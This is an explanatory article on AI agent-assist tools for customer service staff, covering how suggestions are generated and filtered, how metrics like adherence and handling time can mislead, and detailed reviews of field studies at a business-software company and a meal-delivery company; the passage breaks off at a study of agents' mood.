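# AI suggestions to customer service staff: what they improve, when they distract, and how they affect judgement

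## How software suggests the next step to a service agent

An agent-assist system is software that follows what a customer and a company's service employee say to each other and shows the employee information, draft replies or next steps during the conversation. The industry calls these employees agents, but software companies have recently begun to call some of their products "AI agents" too. An AI that answers customers or acts with no employee in between is an autonomous AI system. With an agent-assist system, the employee stays in the conversation, and the customer normally gets only what the employee chooses to send or say.

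Much of the appeal of AI suggestions is that agents spend less time searching. A service desk keeps its rules and product facts in a knowledge base, which can hold thousands of articles, and the agent has to find the right one while somebody waits. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enterprise Sales Copilot*, put a manual search during a sales call at 25 to 65 seconds per question. Their system, from the software company Salesforce, showed an answer in 2.8 seconds on average. This is the developer's own benchmark, and it measures only how soon an answer appears. The quality of the answer is harder to judge and depends on how the software produces it.

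### One refund request, step by step

*Proactive generative knowledge assist*, Google Cloud's manual for one such system, gives the example of a customer who asks in a chat when they will get the refund for a return. The example contains a small mistake.

The software first needs text, which in a chat is the typed message. On the phone, a speech-recognition program has to transcribe the call as it happens, and its errors carry into every later step. Agrawal, De Maria and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining CX with Agentic AI*, describe a phone system from their own company, Minerva CQ, that handles callers in India who switch between Hindi and English. The system shows its prompts in English because not every agent can read Hindi.

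Next, the software has to identify what the customer wants (the "intent"). Customers rarely phrase a request the way help articles do. The Google system generates the search query "Refund processing time" from the refund question and extracts details from the conversation to narrow the search. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a caller asks for a travel plan, and the software turns the request into questions a knowledge base can answer, such as which travel offers are available.

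The software then sends the query to the knowledge base. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes the knowledge base behind a support desk at the bank Capital One. It holds about 8,500 documents, which the bank splits into some 45,000 pieces so that a search can return a passage instead of a whole manual. The search leaves out documents that the agent doesn't have permission to see. Its recall, the share of the needed material that it finds, was 54% for the first result and 84% for the first ten, so the software sometimes bases its suggestion on the wrong passages.

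A large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, then drafts an answer from the question and the retrieved passages. In Google's example, the draft promises the refund 7 days after the company has processed the return. But the passage shown as its source says that processing itself may take up to 7 additional business days once the parcel reaches the seller's return centre. Seven business days also span at least nine calendar days. The article is only a sample in a manual, and the rest of it may support the draft, but an agent who sees only this passage has no grounds for promising 7 days.

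A confidence filter is supposed to catch weak drafts before the agent sees them. The software scores each suggestion and holds back those below a threshold. Which drafts it catches depends on what the score measures. Google Cloud scores suggestions from 0 to 1 by their relevance to the conversation, and the refund draft is highly relevant, so it would presumably pass. If the company sets no threshold, every suggestion passes, according to Google Cloud's *Class SuggestionQueryConfig (2.41.2)*, a reference page for programmers.

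Scoring correctness is harder, because nothing a language model produces while it writes gives the probability that the whole answer is correct (*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, 2026). Builders therefore train a second model to estimate it. At Capital One, agents rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, subject experts check a sample of the rated answers, and a small model learns from those checks which internal states of the language model go with right answers. Without filtering, 90% of answers were correct. When the software hid answers that scored below 0.5, which were 29.9% of the total, 95% of the displayed answers were correct. That works out to roughly 6 wrong and 24 right answers hidden per 100, so an agent can infer very little from an empty panel. Huang and colleagues accept hiding so many right answers because a wrong answer does a bank more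 harm than no answer.

Suggestions that pass the filter appear on the agent's screen. In Cisco's contact-centre software, the panel shows the customer's latest question beside the suggestion, with one button that opens the source and another that copies a chat reply. The source button matters a lot in the refund case, since one click would bring up the business days. But checking the source takes some of the time the system is meant to save.

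### What the agent sees and can do

Besides a draft reply, the panel can show facts, such as an article or the customer's order history, and leave the wording to the agent. Google Cloud's *How-to guides* list draft replies, answers to common questions, articles and analysis of the customer's mood as separate functions. Mood analysis can serve as a warning. The system that Agrawal and colleagues describe displays shifts in mood during the call so that the agent can change tone or pace.

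Other suggestions concern what to do. AWS's *Amazon Q in Connect now recommends step-by-step guides* (2024), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of a customer who wants to open a retirement plan; the software detects this and opens a guide that leads the agent through each step. CX Today's *AWS Launches Step-by-Step Guides for Amazon Connect* reports that such guides can also fill in forms in advance. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes a later version that handles a product return by pulling up the order history, calculating the refund and starting the return process itself. A refund for the wrong amount is harder to undo than a wrong sentence, which the agent can correct in the next message.

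An agent can send a drafted reply as it is, edit it or ignore it. On phone calls, where there is no draft to send, Cisco tells agents to put the guidance into their own conversational style. Some employers allow less choice, and the contact-centre company Genesys warns agents that they may have to use the suggested information word for word.

Some suggestions are proactive, meaning they appear without the agent asking, and others appear only on request. Google's system makes a suggestion by default when a new customer message arrives, and it also answers searches that agents type. At Capital One, agents ask the questions themselves. Cisco's design combines the two approaches. A notification appears unprompted, and the agent clicks to get help. Agrawal and colleagues favour proactive suggestions because, they argue, agents under pressure write poor search queries or have no time to write any.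 A proactive suggestion can also reach an agent who does not know that her answer is wrong and so would never have asked. But it appears whether or not she has attention to spare, and she has to read at least some of it to find out that she does not need it.

### The job around the screen

Service agents have little attention to spare. A chat agent often serves several customers at once and, with each switch, must recall what that customer wanted and what has already been promised. Cisco's panel shows suggestions only for the conversation the agent has open, which keeps the others out of sight but doesn't help the agent remember them. Cognitive load is psychologists' term for how much of a person's working memory a task takes up at a given moment. A good suggestion lowers it by saving the agent a search, but a doubtful one can raise it because the agent has to check a draft as well as deal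 with the customer's problem.

Procedures, limits on authority and time targets also restrict what an agent can do next. For a query about a card transaction, Huang and colleagues describe a sequence in which the agent verifies the customer's identity, obtains consent to open the account, finds the transaction, and only then starts further steps such as flagging it for suspected fraud. A suggestion that skips a step is wrong even if every fact in it is true. Refunds or exceptions above a certain limit commonly need a supervisor's approval, and a fluent draft can contain an offer that the agent has no authority to make. Agents also have targets for how quickly a customer gets a first reply and how long a contact may last.

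### What managers count

Handling time is the length of a contact, usually including time on hold and the time the agent spends writing notes afterwards. Problems solved per hour measures output. Customers give the customer rating in a short survey, typically right after the contact. Repeat contact means the customer comes back with the same problem within a set time, say a week, which is a sign that nobody solved it the first time.

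The refund draft shows how these measures can disagree. The agent sends it unchanged, the chat ends within three minutes, and the customer gives the top rating because they are pleased to have a definite date. By the eighth day the refund hasn't arrived, so the customer writes again. The first agent still scores very well on handling time, solved problems and customer rating. The failure shows up only in repeat contact, and only if the company links the second chat to the first, since a different agent may well have handled the second.

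Suppose one agent closes 60 chats in a shift and another closes 50. Within a week, 15 of the first agent's chats come back, compared with 3 of the second's. The first agent worked faster but solved 45 problems that stayed solved, while the second solved 47. The first agent's returning customers also created 15 extra chats for staff to handle.

An agent with a longer handling time can still finish more chats per hour, even when quality is the same. An agent who handles three chats at once, each lasting 12 minutes, finishes 15 an hour, while one who handles a single chat at a time in 6 minutes finishes 10. Ratings are also an imperfect measure, because not everyone fills in the survey and a customer whose refund the rules forbid may give a low rating to an agent who did everything right.

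So it matters which measures an evaluation uses. Agrawal and colleagues tested their own company's system by comparing 50 agents who had it with 50 who did not. They report an average handling time of 2 minutes 55 seconds with the system and 4 minutes 43 seconds without it. Their other two measures were sales conversion rates, so none of the three would show whether a caller had to ring again. *How can you best use contact center AI?*, from the trade publication TechTarget, warns that AI on top of weak company knowledge can give fast but unhelpful answers. The metrics it recommends include handling time, after-call work and customer satisfaction, but not repeat contact.

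### Following good advice and bad

TechTarget also lists agent adoption, meaning whether staff use the tool at all. A finer measure is adherence, the share of suggestions or chats in which the agent uses what the system proposed, with or without edits. Adherence is easy to compute from logs, and it is tempting to treat a high figure as success.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and sets out the usual terms for describing how people use AI advice. Over-reliance is following a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a right one. Appropriate reliance is following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, which requires that the person can tell them apart.

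Adherence measures none of these. In a hypothetical example, three agents each see 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each uses 80 of them without editing.

| | Right suggestions used (of 80) | Wrong suggestions used (of 20) | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Agent B | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Agent C | 60 | 20 | 80% |

All three agents follow the same share of suggestions, so a manager who looked only at adherence could not tell them apart. Agent A uses every right suggestion and rejects every wrong one. Agent B uses four in five of the right suggestions and the same share of the wrong ones, so her choices have no connection with quality. Agent C does worse than chance, with 20 cases of over-reliance (using a wrong suggestion) and 20 of under-reliance (rejecting a right one).

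Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate, but they list some signs that staff accept suggestions too often. One is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. Another is a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones, which can only be detected by checking each suggestion as well as logging clicks. Agent C shows the second sign, while Agent B shows neither but still passes 16 wrong answers to customers.

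Editing complicates the count further. If an agent corrects a processing time from "7 days" to "up to 7 business days" and then sends the draft, it counts towards adherence in the same way as any other draft the agent uses.

If an agent already had the right answer in mind, her agreement with a correct suggestion does not show whether she can judge advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies therefore have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Live chat seldom works this way. A proactive suggestion may appear before the agent has formed a view, so the log has no first decision to compare with her final one. Asking agents whether they trust the tool is no substitute, since people can report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants, who lack an experienced agent's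 knowledge of the rules.

### Having the tool and using it

Some agents may not use a tool they are given, so its effect can be measured in two ways. The effect of access (the intention-to-treat effect) is the average change from giving agents the tool, whether or not they use it. The effect of use (the local average treatment effect) is the estimated change from using the tool among agents who use it because they were given it.

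Imagine 200 agents. A lottery gives 100 of them the tool, and 40 of those use it. The agents without it solve 10 problems an hour on average; the agents with access, users and non-users together, solve 10.6. The effect of access is 0.6 problems an hour. If the tool changed nothing for the 60 who left it alone, the whole gain came from the 40 users:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ share of agents who use the tool because they have access = 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 problems an hour

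Comparing users directly with non-users would be misleading, because faster agents were keener to try the tool. Suppose the 40 users solve 13 problems an hour and the 60 others solve 9. On these figures, the users would have solved 11.5 without the tool, so it accounts for only 1.5 of the gap of 4. The lottery avoids this problem because it makes the groups with and without access alike on average, including in their share of keen agents.

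For a manager deciding whether to buy the tool for everyone, 0.6 is more useful, as long as uptake stays about the same. The 1.5 is closer to what a designer wants to know, but it applies only to the sort of agent who takes up the tool, and it assumes the tool doesn't affect non-users. That assumption is plausible for on-request suggestions but less so for proactive ones, which appear beside the chat even if an agent ignores them all. Suppose the distraction makes each non-user solve half a problem less an hour, and the average with access is still 10.6. The division still gives 1.5, but the users have really gained 2.25 each, while the other 60 agents have become slower.

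## Drafted replies for 5,172 support agents at a business-software company

The best-known measurement of how access to drafted replies affects agents comes from a company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) analysed 3 million chats by 5,172 of its support agents, some of whom received an agent-assist system during that time. Access to the system raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The weakest agents gained more than twice as much, while the best had no measurable gain and the quality of their work fell slightly.

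The three economists do not name the company, although a prompt in their appendix refers to Intuit's customer support. Most of the agents work in the Philippines, some for the company and some for subcontractors. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend much of that time finding out what is wrong.

### What the supplier trained the tool on

The tool's supplier started with a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of large language models. The rollout began in 2020, so this was almost certainly GPT-3 or an earlier version. The supplier then fine-tuned the model by training it further on past support chats. Labels on the chats recorded whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company regarded the agent as a top performer.

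With these labels, the model could learn habits that nobody had written down as rules. Strong agents, for example, often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong one. The supplier then trained the model further to favour replies that express empathy, provide technical documentation and avoid unprofessional language.

During a chat, the tool automatically suggests replies and links to the company's technical documents. Some suggestions are simple pleasantries, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". Others depend on what the customer said earlier. For example, if a customer can't track employees' hours on business trips, the right reply depends on whether they have the premium version of the software, which may have a fault, or the standard version, which lacks that function. The tool suggests nothing when there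 is too little training data for a situation, and 30–40% of chats had no suggestions in normal operation.

### Comparing agents with and without the tool

Agents could use the tool only after a three-hour online training session, and just two of the supplier's employees ran these sessions. The company had also limited its budget for licences. Managers split each team across several sessions so that customers would not face long waits. In October 2020, about 5% of the agents in an average team had access, and by January 2021 about 70% did. For some months, agents with the tool therefore worked in the same office and did the same job as agents without it.

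A direct comparison between them would mislead, because the agents who eventually got access were already better. They solved 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 among those who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore use a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose one agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 problems an hour after getting the tool, while agents without it go from 1.7 to 1.9 over the same months. The tool gets credit for 0.3, since the other 0.2 would presumably have come anyway. A regression does the same sum for thousands of agents with different starting dates:

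problems solved per hour = agent's usual level + month effect + tenure effect + β × access + error

Access is 1 in the months when the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of access. The agent's usual level accounts for lasting differences between people. The month effect accounts for busy periods such as tax season, and the tenure effect accounts for the improvement that normally comes with time in the job. The method assumes that, without the tool, both groups would have changed in parallel. That would be false if, for example, managers gave the tool first to people who were about to improve anyway.

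The estimate of β is 0.30 problems an hour. Before they had the tool, agents averaged 1.97, so this is a rise of 15%.

Many readers know the figure as 14%, from the working paper that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) published under the same title. They found the same gain of 0.30 problems an hour but divided it by 2.18, the average across all months in the analysis, including those with the tool. The working paper's page at the National Bureau of Economic Research and its entry on SSRN, a preprint site, still show the old abstract with 14% and 5,179 agents. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) also give 14% in *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary for a wider audience.

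Most of the gain was in speed. The average chat, which had taken 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter. Agents finished about 15% more chats an hour, which is more than the shorter chats alone would explain, so they probably also handled more chats at once. The share of chats solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, but this increase could be due to chance, and customer ratings did not change.

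The company's measure of a solved problem uses both the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts, so it should pick up at least some repeat contacts. But some subcontractors did not collect this measure consistently, and the 15% is based on roughly 2,160 agents instead of the full 5,172.

It is more certain that the tool helped than how much it helped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried four newer statistical methods that avoid comparing agents who have just received the tool with agents who already had it. These gave increases of 0.22 to 0.58 problems solved an hour, or 11% to 29% of the starting level. Another check replaced each agent's own start date with the date the first member of their team got access, because managers were less able to favour individuals that way. It gave an increase of 0.55 problems an hour.

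A small randomised pilot in August 2020 also included about 50 agents, but the economists do not know who was in its control group. They could only compare the 22 agents who received the tool with other colleagues who did not yet have it, which gave a gain of 0.20. This comparison is not randomised and 22 people are very few, but all of these checks show a gain.

### Novices gained most, and the best agents' quality fell

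To measure skill, the economists ranked agents against others at the same employer on speed, share of problems solved and customer ratings over the three months before they got access to the AI suggestions. They then estimated the effect of the suggestions for each fifth of the ranking and, separately, by how long agents had been in the job.

| Skill before access | Change in problems solved per hour | Time in the job at access | Change in problems solved per hour |
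|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.53 | Under 1 month | +0.71 |
| Second fifth | +0.32 | 1–2 months | +0.39 |
| Middle fifth | +0.30 | 3–6 months | +0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.26 | 7–12 months | +0.34 |
| Highest fifth | +0.02 | Over 12 months | +0.03 |

The lowest fifth of agents gained 36%. The two figures in the bottom row are too small to distinguish from zero. New agents solve about 1.8 problems an hour at first and take eight to ten months to reach 2.5 without the tool. Agents who had the tool from the start reached that rate in two months.

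This pattern would make sense if the tool passes on what strong agents do, since they have the least to learn from their own methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for further evidence in the wording of the chats, using a score that gives 1 to two texts with the same meaning and 0 to two unrelated texts. The similarity between the strongest and weakest agents' chats was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. Some increase is inevitable when everybody can paste from the same source. But the weaker agents' writing changed more, even though both groups followed a similar share of suggestions, so the drafts were probably closer to how strong agents already wrote. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because the mix of topics may also have changed.

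The tool helped most with problems that agents had little experience of but that the training data covered adequately. Chats about payroll and taxes or account access, which made up half of the total, became about 10% shorter. Chats on moderately rare topics became 14% shorter, and those on the rarest topics, where the model had also seen few examples, became 11% shorter. The company's products and the questions about them were fairly stable, and the economists warn that where products change quickly, suggestions based on old chats could spread outdated practices.

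Agents in the top fifth finished slightly more chats an hour with the tool, but they solved a smaller share of problems and received lower ratings. Both declines were small but statistically significant. The suggestions may have distracted these agents, or the agents may have accepted adequate drafts when they would otherwise have written something better. Nobody measured their attention, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from the data.

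Luck could also explain the decline among top agents. Anyone who ranks at the top for three months has probably had some good luck, and a few weaker months are likely to follow with or without a tool. The economists checked for this by plotting problems solved per hour and found no such fall among the top third, but they did not plot share solved or ratings, the two measures that declined. Luck is less likely to explain the slight fall in quality among agents with more than a year's experience, because that grouping does not select people for a recent good run. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment at Alibaba's marketplace Taobao, also found losses among top agents.

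### Agents followed about four suggestions in ten

The supplier counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average. The middle half of individual agents' monthly rates ranged from 23% to 50%.

Agents who followed more suggestions in their first month gained more. The fifth of agents who followed suggestions least solved 0.21 more problems an hour, and the fifth who followed them most solved 0.43 more. But agents chose how many to follow, so the tool may have been better suited to the chats of those who followed many. Even the fifth who followed them least solved about 10% more problems than before, perhaps because an agent can get an idea from a draft and then write her own reply, or open a linked document.

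Agents followed a larger share of the AI's suggestions over time. The third with the highest initial rate stayed just above 50%, while the third with the lowest started below 20% and had increased their rate by more than half by the fifth month. Agents with over a year in the job were more sceptical at first, following 30% of suggestions compared with 37% for newcomers, but the gap closed within five months. Individual agents' rates also rose, so the overall increase was not only due to sceptics leaving.

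The agents may have learned that the suggestions were good, or they may have got used to accepting them. The first possibility is doubtful for the most skilled agents, whose adherence rose as fast as everyone else's even though the tool did not help them solve more problems and slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider over-reliance a possible explanation.

The data do not show which suggestions were right, so they cannot show whether agents caught the wrong ones. The share of chats solved shows only that, on average, the harm from any wrong suggestions agents used did not outweigh the benefits. Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice can measure whether agents catch it.

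### What agents could do when the tool failed

An agent who copies good replies will solve more problems while the tool is running, whether or not she learns anything. We can tell copying from learning by looking at outages, when the tool stopped working for a few minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed it, and almost no chats received suggestions. If agents had only been copying, their chats during an outage should have returned to their length before the tool was introduced, or become even longer if the agents had lost skill.

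The economists compared chats during large outages, when agents worked without suggestions, with chats from before the agents got access, again adjusting for the month and time in the job. Chats were hardly shorter in outages soon after agents got access, but they were shorter in outages several months later. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month, while those who had followed few showed no steady improvement. The economists' explanation is that agents who try an unfamiliar question or phrase see how the customer reacts, while agents who ignore it never find out.

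The monthly estimates are less clear, and none for the first five months after access passes the usual 5% test for statistical significance. Clearer reductions, mostly of 3 to 9 minutes per chat, begin in the sixth month, but the economists have very few observations that late. Chats in this comparison had also been getting shorter before agents got the tool. Ten months before access, they were about 2 minutes longer than in the last month before it.

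Chats became 15–25% shorter during outages but only 10–15% shorter when the tool was working. The tool should shorten chats at least as much when it is working as when it is down, so chats during outages were probably easier or otherwise different. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that outages were rare and may not have been random.

Brynjolfsson and Li nevertheless take the outages as a sign that the system did not deskill the workforce. The test does suggest that a rapid collapse in speed is unlikely among agents who already knew the job. But it covers only chat length, because the company calculates the share of solved problems by the month, and a chat can be short because the agent gave up early. A few hours without the tool also can't reveal a gradual loss of skill over several years. The test is least informative about agents who had the tool from their first day, because they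 have no earlier chats for comparison. They are also the most likely never to have built the skill.

In experiments outside customer service, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on maths or reading tasks. AI help improved their results at first, but once the researchers took it away, performance dropped sharply and people gave up more readily. The researchers caution against assuming the same holds for all tasks.

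*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that what matters is whether the person still produces, attempts and revises the work. The support agents mostly did, since they turned down more than half of the suggestions and had none in about a third of their chats. That fits the absence of a visible loss, but it does not explain why the agents who followed the most suggestions seem to have learned the most. Customers' reactions may have taught them something that a finished maths answer would not. The agents who took up the tool eagerly may also have been quick learners anyway.

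### Friendlier customers, more fluent English, fewer departures

Customers wrote in a friendlier tone to agents who had the tool. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average tone of their messages had been 0.14 and rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by 0.9 percentage points, or almost a quarter. The agents' own tone hardly changed, because they were already very polite. In the survey afterwards, which asked customers whether they would recommend the agent, the average rating stayed the same.

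Brynjolfsson and colleagues had another language model, Google's Gemini, rate the agents' English from 1 to 5. Scores for sounding like a native speaker rose by 0.25 for agents in the Philippines and by 0.16 for those in the US. Most agents had already scored above 4, so there was little room for improvement. Customers got more fluent messages, but the agents' own English may not have improved, because the rated text included sentences the tool had drafted.

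Among agents with less than six months in the job, those with the tool were also less likely to leave, by about 10 percentage points against a usual rate of 25%. The evidence for this is weaker than for problems solved. An agent leaves only once, so the economists could not compare her with her own past, and managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay. The records also do not separate resignations from dismissals.

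The economists had no pay data, but managers told them that agents' bonuses may have gone up because they depend on speed and problems solved. The managers said bonuses make up 20–40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. But companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents reach them. The economists roughly calculated that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours, so some of the gain for customers and the employer could eventually lead to agents losing their jobs.

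### When the best agents start to follow the tool

The tool depends on chats in which agents found good answers without it. Suppose a tax rule changes. The model has no useful examples yet, so a strong agent works out the answer with a customer. Her chat goes into the training data, and a later version can suggest the same solution to other agents. If she settles for an adequate draft instead, the next version is trained on a chat that the previous version partly wrote. The company's best agents were using more of the drafts each month, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that the supply of new solutions could shrink.

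They found no sign of this during the rollout. Agents who joined late, and so started with a more recently updated model, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early. But the rollout took only a few months and the products changed little, so the old examples would have stayed useful even if the best agents had stopped producing new ones.

The bonuses do little to encourage new solutions. An agent who spends an extra half hour on an unfamiliar problem finishes fewer chats that day, and her answer mostly benefits colleagues who later see it as a suggestion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose paying agents for what they contribute to the model's training. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask their strongest agents to review suggestions and write better ones. Those hours would have to be counted separately, because agents close no chats while improving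 suggestions.

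## Suggested replies at a meal-delivery company, and answers that came too fast

At the software company, managers gave drafted replies first to agents who were already better than their colleagues. A US meal-delivery company instead gave its 138 chat agents access to suggested replies on different dates during 2021, and those dates were meant to be random. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) used more than 250,000 chats to measure the effect. Agents with the tool answered each message 22% faster, and customers sounded more positive by the end of the chat. But the tool could do little about faulty deliveries, and when a chatbot had already failed the customer, a very fast reply could make things worse.

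### The tool and the random dates

For *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025), the same two researchers also surveyed agents about their mood. Both papers call the meal company "Company X" and the tool's supplier "L.ai", and both give 18 January 2021 as the date of first access, so they almost certainly describe the same rollout.

L.ai grew out of Crisis Text Line, a charity that offers mental health support by text message, and trained its model on more than 3 million customer service conversations. During a chat, the tool suggests a reply or advises the agent how to respond. The suggested replies follow four steps: an offer to help, an apology, an acknowledgement of the customer's feelings, and thanks. The company did not tell customers that AI was involved.

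The last agents got access on 29 September. The company told each agent privately the day before their access began, and because agents worked from home, they had little chance to hear about the tool from colleagues. Zhang and Narayandas write that they assigned the dates at random, but also call the assignments "essentially randomized", which is a weaker claim.

*Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* therefore tests whether any of five characteristics of an agent predicted when she got the tool: time in the job, reply speed, chats per day, messages per chat, and whether she worked only in chat or also on the phone or email. None did to a statistically significant degree, but with so few agents, the test could miss a moderate difference. Agents who worked only in chat got the tool about 29 days earlier than the others, which may or may not be due to chance.

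Agents with the tool also do not seem to have received easier customers. The company sent each new chat to whichever agent was free, and after agents got access, their customers started out in much the same mood and with the same kinds of request as before. The results also did not change as more agents got the tool, as they might have if faster agents had been taking work from colleagues without it.

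### Faster replies, but not necessarily shorter chats

The method is much the same as at the software company, but the outcome here is the logarithm of the time an agent takes to answer a message. The estimated effect of access is −0.250, or about 22% less time (e^−0.250 ≈ 0.78), so a reply that used to take 60 seconds now takes about 47. Two other methods, which deal better with agents starting on different dates, gave −0.18 and −0.40, or 16% and 33% less time, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The improvement appeared as soon as agents got access and stayed about the same over the next 30 days.

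Faster replies don't necessarily reduce the total time an agent spends on a chat. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the experiment, reports that agents with the tool also sent more messages. If replies come 22% faster but a chat needs 28% more of them, the agent spends as long on the chat as before. The researchers see the longer exchanges as a benefit, because a quick answer encourages the customer to write back. That is plausible for somebody choosing a meal plan, but a customer may also write more because the first answer didn't address their question.

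New agents gained most, as they did at the software company. The summary gives a 70.3% reduction in reply time for a hypothetical agent at the very start of the job, and equates access to the tool with nearly five months of experience. When Zhang and Narayandas split the agents' data at the median of 190 days in the job, replies became about 36% faster in the less experienced half and 28% faster in the other. The same method gave 33% overall, so the newer half gained only slightly more than average. A team of agents who have been there for a few months is therefore unlikely to see a 70% reduction.

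### More apologies in the chats

To find out what the agents wrote differently, the researchers used a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to label whether each agent message expressed empathy, whether it gave information, and whether it offered a solution. Chats with the tool scored higher on all three, and the largest rise was in empathy.

The scores count messages, so an agent who sends more of them can score higher on all three even if the mix stays the same. One would also expect the empathy score to rise when the tool's standard reply contains an apology and a line about the customer's feelings. The rise does not show that the agents felt more sympathy or had more attention to spare for the customer.

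Llama also had trouble recognising empathy. In early rounds it often counted routine greetings as empathy, so the researchers rewrote its instructions and checked 200 labelled messages after each round. The final instructions are still contradictory. They state that a simple "Thank you" is not empathetic enough, but one of their examples labels "Thank you. Let me check that here. One moment." as empathetic. When the researchers compared Llama with two other language models on 1,000 conversations, Llama still tended to overestimate empathy slightly.

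Customers' last messages were 0.45 points more positive when the agent had the tool, on a scale with a maximum of 2 and after adjusting for the tone of their first message. The two alternative methods gave 0.42 and 0.28. The gain was larger when the customer started out unhappy. This pattern remained after the researchers removed the chats that began positively, so it was not only because unhappy customers had more room to improve.

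The tone of a customer's last message is weak evidence that the agent solved the problem. Agents usually ask at the end whether they can help with anything else, and many customers reply "Thank you", often before they can know whether the solution has worked. In the researchers' data, a more positive ending was associated with more empathetic and informative messages, and much more weakly with messages that offered a solution.

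### Cancellations and repeated complaints

The gain in tone depended on why the customer had written. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* gives estimates for the roughly 162,000 chats in which the customer's purpose was known:

| Customer's purpose | Gain in the tone of the last message |
|---|---|
| Cancel the subscription | +0.41 |
| Something other than a complaint | +0.41 |
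| Repeat an earlier complaint | +0.26 |
| All other purposes | +0.32 |

In cancellation chats, agents with the tool offered more solutions and more sympathy. When one customer wanted to cancel because of dietary restrictions, the tool suggested offering a plan with low-fat meals. The usual response would have been to cancel the subscription or offer a discount. The customer's tone improved, and such an offer also gives the company a chance to keep a subscriber. But a customer who has firmly decided to leave may find the same offer an obstacle, and the average tone would not show how many felt that way.

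The tool sped up replies to repeated complaints more than it did for any other purpose, and agents gave more information, but they did not offer more solutions. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries. The tool could use company data to trace the errors to a newly opened fulfilment centre, and the agent could explain this and offer credit. The customer replied that this was "not a solution" and asked what the company would do about the cause, which no chat agent could fix, however good the suggested reply.

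The Harvard Business School AI Institute concludes that the mood of these customers barely improved, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The estimated gain of 0.26 is smaller than the others but not close to zero, and it is so imprecise that the true gain could equal the 0.32 estimated for other purposes. The evidence that agents had no more solutions to offer is easier to interpret, because it fits the cases of wrong deliveries, where the fault lay outside the chat. The most useful measure for these customers would be repeat contact, since a polite chat does little for them if the next delivery is wrong too. Researchers did examine repeat contact at Taobao.

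How often agents used the suggestions did not match how much the suggestions helped. Compared with chats under "all other purposes", the share of suggestions agents used was 2.7 percentage points higher in cancellation chats and 4.7 points lower when the customer had no complaint. Yet tone improved by the same amount in cancellation and no-complaint chats. The mismatch may be partly because the researchers counted a suggestion as used only if the agent sent it without edits.

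Agents also copied a slightly larger share of suggestions as the day went on, about one percentage point more for every 20 chats. The researchers suggest that agents were getting tired. The suggestions are unlikely to have been better later in the day, because the supplier did not update the model during the study. If tiredness is the reason, agents accept drafts that they would have rewritten earlier in the day, although an increase this small would hardly matter to customers. As at the software company, the data do not show which suggestions were correct.

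### After a failed chatbot, slower replies did better

Some customers reached a human agent after the company's chatbot had failed to understand them. If the agent replied very quickly, these customers suspected that they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved their mood, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. In other chats, customers generally like a quick answer.

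The evidence for the effect of the delay itself is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the tool, because the experiment randomised when agents got access to the tool, not how long they waited before each reply. An agent who takes longer may also have read the failed chatbot conversation and written a better answer, and the customer may be responding to the better answer rather than the delay.

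If customers really do react to the speed, the company could try one of two remedies that Zhang and Narayandas suggest. It could delay the suggestions, or tell customers that a human agent is answering and that AI only offers suggestions. A delay makes everyone wait longer and works by making the reply look more human. The company never mentioned the AI, and customers were partly right to suspect it, since a program may have written the message that a person sent. Telling them would correct their mistake without hiding the part they had guessed. It might also put some of them off, and only a test could show which approach works better.

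The agents also used a slightly smaller share of suggestions after a chatbot failure, by about 1.8 percentage points. They may have trusted the AI less after seeing the chatbot fail, or they may have guessed that the customer would not want another reply that sounded automatic. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. To counter a loss of trust, the researchers propose reminding agents how well they have performed with the tool. That could backfire, because a request that the chatbot handled badly may well lead to bad suggestions too, and agents may be right to become more careful.

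### Agents were happier in chat and unhappier elsewhere

For the study of agents' mood, the company asked agents at the end of each working day how they felt, on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy", and whether they had worked in chat, on the phone or by email. The tool was available only in chat, so agents who never worked in chat served as a comparison.

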